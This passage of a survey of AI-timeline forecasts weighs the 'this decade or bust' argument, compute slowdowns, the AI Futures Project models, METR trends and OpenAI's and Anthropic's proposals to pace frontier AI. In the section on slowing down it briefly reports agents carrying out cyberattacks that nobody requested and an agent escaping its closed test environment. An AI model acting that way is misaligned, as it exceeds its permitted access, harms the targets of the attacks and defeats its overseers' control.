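Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he gave Patel a very different account of where AI was heading. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said that another age of research was beginning. He thought a 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models could do. He later added that "something important" would still be missing.

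If compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would increase a hundredfold in just under three years, by late 2028. So Sutskever expected that most of the compute companies could add before this fast growth ends would not be enough for AGI without a new idea. But he was optimistic that researchers would find one before long.

This view supports neither half of the argument. 2030 is a turning point only if finding the missing idea takes larger and larger experiments. The same applies to Patel's complaint about continual learning.

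The results of 2026 count somewhat against Sutskever's forecast. 80,000 Hours reports that in October AI solved hundreds of the most important open problems in mathematics, which is a transformation, at least in that field. But the companies publish too little about their models to show how much of this came from scale and how much from new methods, so Sutskever could fairly say that some of it came from research.

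### Inside knowledge and commercial interests

People at AI companies see models before the public does, and some of their short-term predictions have been good. Douglas said in May 2025 that within a year, software agents would do close to what a junior engineer does in a day, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. METR's figures suggest he was about right. Its result for September 2026 and the recent rate of doubling imply that the best models in May 2026 could complete roughly eight-hour tasks half of the time.

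A prediction can also come true but mean less than people thought. In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months, which many people took to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He later told Patel that AI had reached the 90% mark at Anthropic, but called this "a very weak criterion".

Inside knowledge is also mostly about models and algorithms, which matter most for the first half of the argument. The second half depends on chip factories, power plants and investors, where employees of AI companies have less of an advantage. When Patel asked about wafer production, Douglas guessed at the share that AI chips took up and said, "we need Dylan in here for this".

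The speakers' interests probably affect which half of the argument they talk about. A company that is raising money gains from saying that AGI is near, but not from adding that progress will slow sharply if AGI does not arrive by the predicted date. In January 2025, hints from OpenAI's staff led some enthusiasts to believe that the company had already made the breakthrough. Fortune noted that the staff were promoting new reasoning models at the time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and told investors that its products could address a $30 trillion market. Douglas had no financial reason to bring up the slowdown, which makes his remark somewhat more credible, though it was only a few sentences in a long conversation.

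Sutskever has the opposite incentive. His company had raised $3 billion, far less than its larger rivals spend, so it can beat them only if ideas matter more than scale.

Leaders' spending is harder to fake than their statements. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was buying compute more cautiously than the largest technology companies because Amodei thought that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. If he had been certain of a "country of geniuses" within a year or two, he might have bought more. However, he can be confident about AI's future capabilities and still be unsure how soon customers will pay for them, and a company that has ordered too many chips can go bankrupt before the revenue arrives.

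### Slowing down on purpose

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the argument focused on when fast growth in money, chips, power, data and the supply of researchers would end. They barely addressed the possibility that the companies would choose to slow down. OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had treated this as impractical in 2023, when they wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime.

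By late 2026 the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were both proposing limits on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. That same month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being tested, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

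#### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that if superintelligence could be had only by people giving up control of their future, they would prefer not to build it at all. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also describe it as imperative to keep building smarter AI.

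Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's own scores. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

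$L$ is the model's loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

According to scaling laws, loss falls predictably as effective compute rises. A minimum on loss therefore roughly caps the effective compute used in pretraining, whether it comes from more chips or better algorithms. A cap on raw compute would not limit the gains from better algorithms. A METR commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

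Agreed limits like these would take effect because AI had become very capable, whereas the timing of a chip shortage doesn't depend on how close AI is to human level. The limits would therefore lower the yearly chance of further advances just when it would otherwise be highest. But companies could keep building data centres in the meantime, and would have unused compute ready when they passed a limit. That looks more like a delay than a bust, unless the safeguards never become good enough or investors stop paying for more chips because companies have lost the revenue from better models.

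The limits might also come too late to affect AGI, because Altman and Brockman want to restrict how far AI exceeds people, and AGI only has to match people. They suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but as Constantin notes, they don't say where to set it, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to companies that don't.

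#### How much slower?

Anthropic made more specific promises on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, while still describing a stop or pause as "infeasible and undesirable". After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the promises to cost much.

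Waiting periods of a few weeks would hardly change a forecast of when AGI arrives. Even if effective compute stopped growing for six weeks, developers would lose only about an eighth of an order of magnitude at the growth rate 80,000 Hours uses. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares a 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that the most dangerous stretch of AI development will last six model generations, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

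#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

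He thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, though. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. That stage already takes up most of training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, so a limit on pretraining loss alone would leave most of training compute unrestricted.

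## Forecasters who build a compute slowdown into their models

Several forecasters assume that compute will grow more slowly from the late 2020s, and they specify when the slowdown starts and how large it is. Its effect on their forecasts ranges from a few months to decades, depending mostly on how much further they think AI has to go when the slowdown begins.

### AI 2027 and its first models

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, says in AXRP's *Eli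 Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, though one could debate whether that means the median or the mode.

The dates came from two models of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI scores would level off on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then how long AI would take to gain the remaining abilities, such as handling huge codebases and working without automatic feedback.

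Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built a slowdown into the second model. They halved the growth rate of compute from 2029, because investment would be hard to keep increasing if no superhuman coder had arrived. They also halved the rate of progress due to human researchers from about 2028, when they expected the research workforce to start growing more slowly. Lifland's results were:

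| Model | Version | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Task length | May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

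All four forecasts have the shape of the "this decade or bust" argument, with an early peak and a very long tail. Many of the models' inputs are lognormal, which produces an early peak by itself, and the models also allow task length to grow faster and faster. These two features contribute more to the peak than the compute slowdown does.

When Lifland revised the growth schedules in May 2025, the new compute schedule moved the benchmarks model's median by two months and the new staff schedule moved it by four. Neither changed the task-length model's median, because half of that model's simulations produced a superhuman coder by February 2029, when slower growth had hardly begun. An error in the benchmarks model's code shifted its median more, by about nine months, because it overstated how much partly automated research speeds up progress.

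Two readers disagreed in *Comments on AI 2027* about how sharp the slowdown could be. One thought that if AGI would take until 2028 at current growth rates, then on some plausible financial assumptions it wouldn't arrive until the mid-2030s or later. The other was very sceptical of such a sharp slowdown, and expected that AI close to AGI in 2027 would bring in more revenue and keep investment going. If AGI is one year away when growth slows, halving the pace would make it two years away, and the pace would have to fall to an eighth to make it eight years away.

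### One year out of five

AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model*, in which progress depends on training compute, compute for experiments, human researchers and the work that AI itself does. The main early milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. A later milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

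With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old task-length model did with comparable assumptions. About one of those years came from projecting slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff. Another came from including compute for experiments, which the old model had left out. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. Updates to other settings added the remaining year.

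Lifland then adjusted the model's output for its possible mistakes and for shortages of data. His own forecast for the automated coder gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, therefore averages about 11% between mid-2027 and mid-2032 and about 3% from then until 2085. When a reader asked about the forecast's uncertainty, the AI Futures Project gave slower growth in compute and staff as one reason for the long tail.

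The one-year delay from slower compute and hiring still matters less than some of the other guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. It points out that one of those 33 could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of task length takes more or less progress than the one before.

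### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. If that continued, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. On this estimate too, the slowdown delays the step by between half a year and a year.

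They also thought that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was then a year old, though they were very unsure. If they were right, the growth of the largest training runs had already stalled while AI kept improving.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. The model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who now thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks one year long, instead of three.

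Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method in August. It starts from "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that the excess over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

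$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which gives May 2028. Methods based on revenue and task length gave similar dates.

Brendan Halstead's forecast in the August update comes closest to a direct test of "this decade or bust". He gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That is an average of about 18 percentage points a year until 2030 and four a year for the next five years. If there is no automated coder by January 2030, the chance of one arriving is then about 13% a year, a little over half the equivalent rate before 2030. This is a rough guide because Halstead had doubts about the model. He wrote that the AI Futures Project had not updated its compute projections since December, and that he now expected companies to spend more than those projections implied.

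#### What "AI 2040" means

Between these updates the group published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the title does not mean that the group moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it by ten years. The delay is a policy choice and is not caused by a shortage of chips or money. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays of this kind.

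#### The November forecast

The biggest change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

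These forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of their simpler methods extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and still reaches the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

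If they are right, a compute slowdown in 2029 would come too late to affect these milestones. But the model gave a probability of under 4% to what its makers now think has happened, so it was wrong about something important, and they hadn't settled what that was when they published the new dates.

Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he thinks people are revising their dates too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence only about AI automating AI research. The report has no evidence on whether this would quickly produce AI that matches experts in every other field. People who expect AGI much later usually accept that AI may become very good at AI research, but they doubt that expert-level AI in other fields would quickly follow, partly because developers would still have to collect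 data in those fields.

### Longer tasks, longer delays

A compute slowdown causes a much longer delay if AI still has a long way to go when the slowdown begins. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and METR's Joel Becker, estimates the delay in progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

Their model ties task length to compute in three steps. The length of tasks that AI can complete depends on effective compute. Algorithmic progress depends on how fast compute for experiments grows. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. If $H$ is task length and $R$ is total research compute, then

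$$\text{growth rate of } H = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of } R.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when experimental compute rises by 1%. The 1 inside the brackets is the direct effect of a larger training run. Whitfill and his colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95. Multiplying $\gamma$ by the sum in brackets gives close to 0.9, so task length should grow nearly as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at almost the same rate.

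They checked whether $\gamma$ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude, though the trend flattens slightly at the top.

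For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025. Growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. The delays, compared with a simple extension of the trend, are:

| Task length | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because AI has to cover more of the distance at the slow pace. Suppose a milestone would arrive at time $T$ on the old trend, the slowdown begins at $S$, and progress then runs at a fraction $r$ of its former pace. The delay is

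$$(T-S)\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right).$$

If the pace falls to a third of what it was, a milestone due one year after the slowdown arrives two years late, and one due three years after it arrives six years late. If the flattening at the top of the fit is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

The paper extended a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, but since it appeared, that length has doubled about every four months. At this pace, AI would complete month-long tasks half of the time by late 2027, before the compute slowdown in OpenAI's projections, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. AI would complete even 80% of such tasks in 2028, about when the slowdown begins.

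In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that the faster trend might not last, because it probably came from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which couldn't continue at the same pace. If the doubling time returns to its old value, the projected delays would apply again.

The paper's most disputable assumption is that extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing once compute is scarce. Including human staff changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's recent hiring counted, halving compute growth slows the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, since their number isn't limited by recruitment. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that they already do. But Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, the acceleration should fade when compute growth slows, as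 Whitfill and his colleagues would expect.

### Erdil and Besiroglu: a slowdown with much further to go

Ege Erdil also expects compute growth to slow. Writing for Epoch AI in April 2025, he gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or around 2045. He noted that most people would consider this quite aggressive. Some economists thought full automation might take more than 100 years.

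He and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, explained their reasoning to Patel that month. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012. AI had gained roughly one major new ability for every three orders of magnitude, such as playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about mathematics and code. They thought an AI remote worker might need several more abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and video as people do. But limits on power, chips and money left room for only about three or four more orders of magnitude of fast growth.

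On this count, fast growth provides enough compute for about one more major ability. If AI lacks three, it needs about nine orders of magnitude more compute, five or six of which have to come after the slowdown. Even if compute then doubled every year, that would take another 17 to 20 years, until the late 2040s. If AI lacks only one, the same reasoning gives a date around 2030. The slowdown is the same in both cases, so accepting it doesn't commit a forecaster to an early date, and it gives those who think AI lacks a lot a reason to expect AGI later.

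Counting abilities this way is very rough. Nobody has a rule for deciding which abilities are major, and the three on the list may not need equal amounts of compute. AI has also improved faster on one of them than the count suggests, since it can now complete software tasks that take people two working days.

Erdil had two further reasons for a late date. He doubted the usual exception to the argument, that AI could speed up its own development through better software without more chips. This is probably his most important disagreement with Kokotajlo. He also expected AI agents to be held back by Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people do effortlessly, such as seeing and moving, are often harder to automate than tasks people find difficult, such as chess.

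Erdil is the first author of the paper on GATE, Epoch AI's model of how compute drives automation, but his own date for AGI isn't simply the output of a compute model. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give a date of 2034, about a decade before Erdil's median.

#### Barnett's debate with Erdil and Kokotajlo's reply

Erdil debated the question with Matthew Barnett in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, an Epoch AI podcast from March 2025. Barnett, whose 2023 forecast had 2029 as the most likely year, argued for the earlier date. They forecast when growth in US output would exceed 5%, a milestone that would take longer to reach than AGI because companies have to put the technology to use. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as 2055 to 2060.

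Even so, both rejected economic models that treat AI as just another technology, which would count against AGI dates a century away. They also rejected models in which human labour becomes obsolete immediately, which would count against the most dramatic forecasts for the next few years.

Kokotajlo answered lists of missing abilities more directly in December 2025, writing that the past ten years had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He found only two of the remaining limitations especially plausible, the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that models need, and he wasn't sure that either had to be overcome to automate AI research. He argued that companies could automate most of the research by training much larger versions of current systems on longer and more varied exercises. New methods for the missing abilities would then follow soon.

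That reply works only if automated research can find those methods without a large increase in compute or in data from the outside world. Erdil denies that it can, and Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck on less clearly defined work is plausible. The mathematical results of 2026 support Kokotajlo's view of how quickly limitations are overcome, but they come from a field where a computer can check the answers.

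### The 2026 expert panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

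These dates are close to Erdil's, but the milestone is harder than full automation of remote work, since an AI could replace most workers in an occupation without beating the best tenth of them. A single occupation where AI lags, such as psychotherapy, would delay the date even if AI were very good at everything else. The panel also answered before METR's report and the autumn's mathematical proofs. On the other hand, the dates leave out the possibility that the milestone is reached after 2100 or never, and including it would push the medians later.

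The medians don't show whether the panel expects the yearly chance of AGI to peak before 2030 and then fall. A forecaster with a median of 2050 would put about 8% on the period before 2030 if they spread the probability evenly over the years until 2050. If they put 15% on that period, the chance would be about four percentage points a year before 2030 and under two afterwards, which fits "this decade or bust". If they put 3% on it, the yearly chance would rise after 2030.

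## How the versions differ in premises and dates

The argument's proponents disagree about what counts as AGI, what stops the fast growth and how long the wait would then be. In the table, a dash means the author gives no figure or definition.

| Author | Date of the text | Meaning of AGI | First limit to bind | When fast growth ends | Probability of AGI before then | What "much later" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
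| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's work and basically all remote jobs | Not ranked: spending, chip specialisation, research talent | After the early 2030s | — (most likely year "later this decade or so") | "A long way out", at a pace "multiples slower" |
| Todd | March 2025 | AI that matches people at most knowledge work | Money | 2028–2032 | About 50% by about 2030 (30% to 80% depending on the day) | — (the world looks more or less normal) |
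| Todd | October 2026 | AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | Chip production | Gradually, after 2028 | 40%, give or take 25 points | Early 2030s in the medium scenario, decades in the long one |
| Nesov | May 2025 | — ("crucial capability thresholds") | Money | 2027–2029 | — | "Possibly decades"; compute repeats its 2022–2028 growth by about 2050 |
| Patel | June 2025 | — (nearest: AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does) | Not ranked: chips, power, share of GDP | About 2030 | — (even odds of the nearest milestone by 2032) | The 2030s or even the 2040s |
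| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Uses narrower milestones, starting with the automated coder | Not ranked: chips, investment, hiring, energy | Gradually, from about 2029 | — (Lifland: automated coder 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032) | Lifland: 10% chance of no automated coder by 2085 |

Only Todd gives a probability of AGI before the slowdown, and his two figures use somewhat different definitions of AGI. In 2025 he was mainly interested in AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research, and thought that AI able to do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might take longer. His 2026 definition is stricter. In both versions he also says that giving AGI less than a 10% chance before 2030 would be "clearly overconfident", as 80,000 Hours puts it.

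The last row leaves out a disagreement within the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo uses the same model as Lifland with his own settings, and he put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at only 6%. So two people can accept the same kind of slowdown and still differ by decades on how late AGI would come in the slow outcomes. The row uses the December 2025 forecast because it describes the model's inputs most fully, but the group has since moved its dates forward.

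Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* has no row because it is a source of premises, not a version of the argument. It shows how unusual fourfold yearly growth is. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest, from 1980 to 1987. Solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015. Those periods lasted seven to nine years, whereas by Aschenbrenner's count, training compute had already been growing more than threefold a year for about a decade and a half by 2024. The comparison makes an eventual slowdown plausible but doesn't show when it would come.

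### Growth rates in common units

The authors measure growth in different ways. Aschenbrenner counts OOMs over four years, while the others mostly give yearly multiples. A multiple of $m$ a year is $\log_{10} m$ OOMs a year, which gives:

| Version | What the figure counts | OOMs a year during fast growth | OOMs a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Training compute and algorithms | 1.25 | — |
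| Todd, 2025 | Total compute and algorithms | 0.95 | 0.35 or 0.18 |
| Todd, 2026 | Training compute and algorithms | 1.08 | 0.31 to 0.72 |
| Nesov | Training compute alone | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Patel | Training compute alone | 0.60 | — |
| AI Futures Project, as METR approximates it | Compute alone | 0.41 | 0.30 in 2030, falling to 0.10 by 2058 |

Aschenbrenner's figure covers the four fastest years in Situational Awareness, and his average for the whole decade is about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Todd's two later rates for 2025 come from two ways of reading his "50% annually". The rate is 0.35 OOMs a year if compute and algorithms each slow to 50% growth, and 0.18 if their combined growth is 50%. His range for 2026 comes from his estimate that two years' worth of progress would take three to seven years.

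The 1.25 is about twice Patel's 0.60, but Patel's number leaves out algorithms. On training compute alone, Aschenbrenner's trend is 0.5, Nesov's 0.55 and Patel's 0.60, so the three nearly agree.

Figures for compute alone can also measure different things. Todd's 2025 comparison uses all the compute available for training and running AI, which 80,000 Hours says is growing about threefold a year because spending on chips doubles and the chips become 1.6 times as efficient. Training compute has grown fourfold a year because training has taken a larger share of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow only 2.25-fold a year, or 0.35 OOMs, to the end of 2027. That figure isn't directly comparable with Nesov's 0.55, which measures growth in the largest systems built from that stock.

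Algorithmic progress makes the "afterwards" column even harder to compare. Without algorithms, Nesov's rate falls to about a quarter of what it was. If algorithms added a steady threefold gain each year, or 0.48 OOMs, the combined rate would fall by only two fifths, from 1.03 to 0.62. Nesov doubts, however, that most algorithmic gains multiply in this way. Those who include algorithms also use different rates. METR starts its simpler model with a fivefold yearly gain in software efficiency, or 0.70 OOMs.

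### Two versions with the same spread

Aschenbrenner and Todd both count compute and algorithms together, so we can compare them fairly using the formula from the first section. Suppose that in January 2025 AGI was up to 12 OOMs of effective compute away, with every OOM equally likely, and that fast growth ends at the start of 2030. Aschenbrenner gives no growth rate after that, so "multiples slower" here means a third as fast.

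At Aschenbrenner's rate of 1.25 OOMs a year, each of the five fast years accounts for about 10% of the probability, for a total of 52%. At Todd's rate of 0.95 OOMs, each accounts for 8%, for a total of 40%. After 2030, each year accounts for about 3.5% at Aschenbrenner's rates, and 2.9% or 1.5% at Todd's.

The next table repeats the calculation for a narrower and a wider spread. Each cell gives the chance of AGI before 2030, then the date at which the total chance reaches 50%.

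| Width of the spread | Aschenbrenner (1.25, then 0.42) | Todd, 2025 (0.95, then 0.35) | Todd, 2025 (0.95, then 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 100%; mid-2027 | 80%; early 2028 | 80%; early 2028 |
| 12 OOMs | 52%; late 2029 | 40%; mid-2033 | 40%; end of 2036 |
| 20 OOMs | 31%; start of 2039 | 24%; late 2044 | 24%; late 2059 |

The chance of AGI before 2030 depends much more on the spread than on whose growth rate is used. Replacing Todd's growth rate with Aschenbrenner's adds 12 percentage points in the middle row. With Todd's rates, narrowing the spread from 20 OOMs to 6 adds 56 percentage points.

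The growth rate after 2030 doesn't affect that chance, but it can greatly change the date when the odds reach 50%. With 20 OOMs to cover, the two readings of Todd's sentence give dates 15 years apart. With 6 OOMs, both readings give the same date because it falls before the slowdown.

As long as the spread is even and some of it remains, the yearly chance of AGI falls by the same factor as growth, whatever the spread's width. That factor is 3 with the rates assumed for Aschenbrenner, and 2.7 or 5.4 with Todd's. An author can therefore argue that the yearly chance will drop around 2030 without saying how far away AGI is. To conclude that AGI will probably come before 2030, an author also needs some view of that distance, and most of these authors never state one.

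#### The spread behind Todd's odds

Todd's odds allow an estimate of the spread he had in mind. Five years at 0.95 OOMs a year cover 4.8 OOMs. If that is half of an even spread, the whole is about 9.5 OOMs wide. His odds vary from day to day between 30% and 80%, which correspond to widths of 16 and 6 OOMs, so his estimate of how far away AGI might be can change by ten OOMs.

By October 2026, about 1.7 of the 9.5 OOMs had passed without AGI. Rescaling for the remaining OOMs gives a 39% chance before 2030, close to the 40% that Todd now gives his fast scenario. His figure may therefore have fallen because less fast growth was left, not because he became more sceptical. The match could be a coincidence, though, because he also adopted a stricter definition of AGI, which would lower his estimate, and saw AI improve faster than he expected, which would raise it.

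His 2026 odds also fit his 2026 growth rates. From October 2026 to the end of 2029, growth of 1.08 OOMs a year covers 3.5 OOMs. If 40% of the probability falls in that range and the probability is spread evenly, the full range is 8.8 OOMs wide, and the 30% for his medium scenario covers another 2.6. Covering those 2.6 OOMs between 2030 and the end of 2035 requires growth of 0.44 OOMs a year. At that rate, progress that recently took two years would take about five, which is where his estimate for a slowdown in compute alone meets his estimate for a slowdown in both compute and hiring.

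### What "2030" rounds off

Nesov expects fast growth to end between 2027 and 2029. METR's approximation of the AI Futures Project's inputs puts the break in growth in 2029, and Patel describes what happens "after 2030". Todd's decisive period runs from 2028 to 2032, and Aschenbrenner's slow period starts only after the early 2030s. So "2030" stands for a range of about five years. Epoch AI's 2024 study covered the years up to 2030, which probably helped make that year the usual figure.

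Under Todd's 2025 rates, with the milder later rate of 0.35 and the 12-OOM spread, the chance of AGI by the start of 2033 is 39% if growth slows at the start of 2028 and 64% if it stays fast until 2033. Each extra year of fast growth adds five percentage points.

The range also affects what people should conclude in January 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. By Nesov's dates, the slow period would already have begun, and the chance of AGI in each coming year would be low. By Aschenbrenner's, fast growth could continue for another year or more. Some of the difference arises because Nesov is dating the end of growth in spending on training systems. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expected progress to slow visibly only two or three years after that.

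### Three disagreements that move the dates

Much of the variation in the first table comes from different assumptions about which input runs out first, how sharply growth then falls, and whether AI takes over AI research in time.

#### Which input runs out first

Money is the constraint that success can most easily remove, because a company with a better model earns more and can borrow more. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov described a scenario in which AI stays only mildly useful. A leading company would spend about $200 billion every two years on five gigawatts of data centres, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings and power. Capacity might slowly reach ten gigawatts in the 2030s, since the buildings outlast the chips and needn't be replaced with them. Spending would level off, and compute would keep growing only because chips improve.

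He also doubted that the first five-gigawatt sites for a single AI company would arrive in 2028, as the trend required. He thought two-gigawatt sites were more likely that year, with five-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. The two leading companies now each expect to pass five gigawatts in 2026, though across many sites and uses, so Todd seems right to have shifted his focus from money to chip production.

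If chip-making machines run out first, progress could slow around 2030 and recover once suppliers have expanded. If spending has already reached the most the economy can bear, the slowdown could last for decades, as Aschenbrenner suggests. The supply of researchers is a different kind of limit because AI could replace them.

Patel and the AI Futures Project expect several limits to arrive at about the same time. That makes a slowdown more likely, since removing one limit leaves the others. It also makes their forecasts harder to test, because plentiful money or power in 2028 wouldn't count against them.

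#### How sharply growth falls

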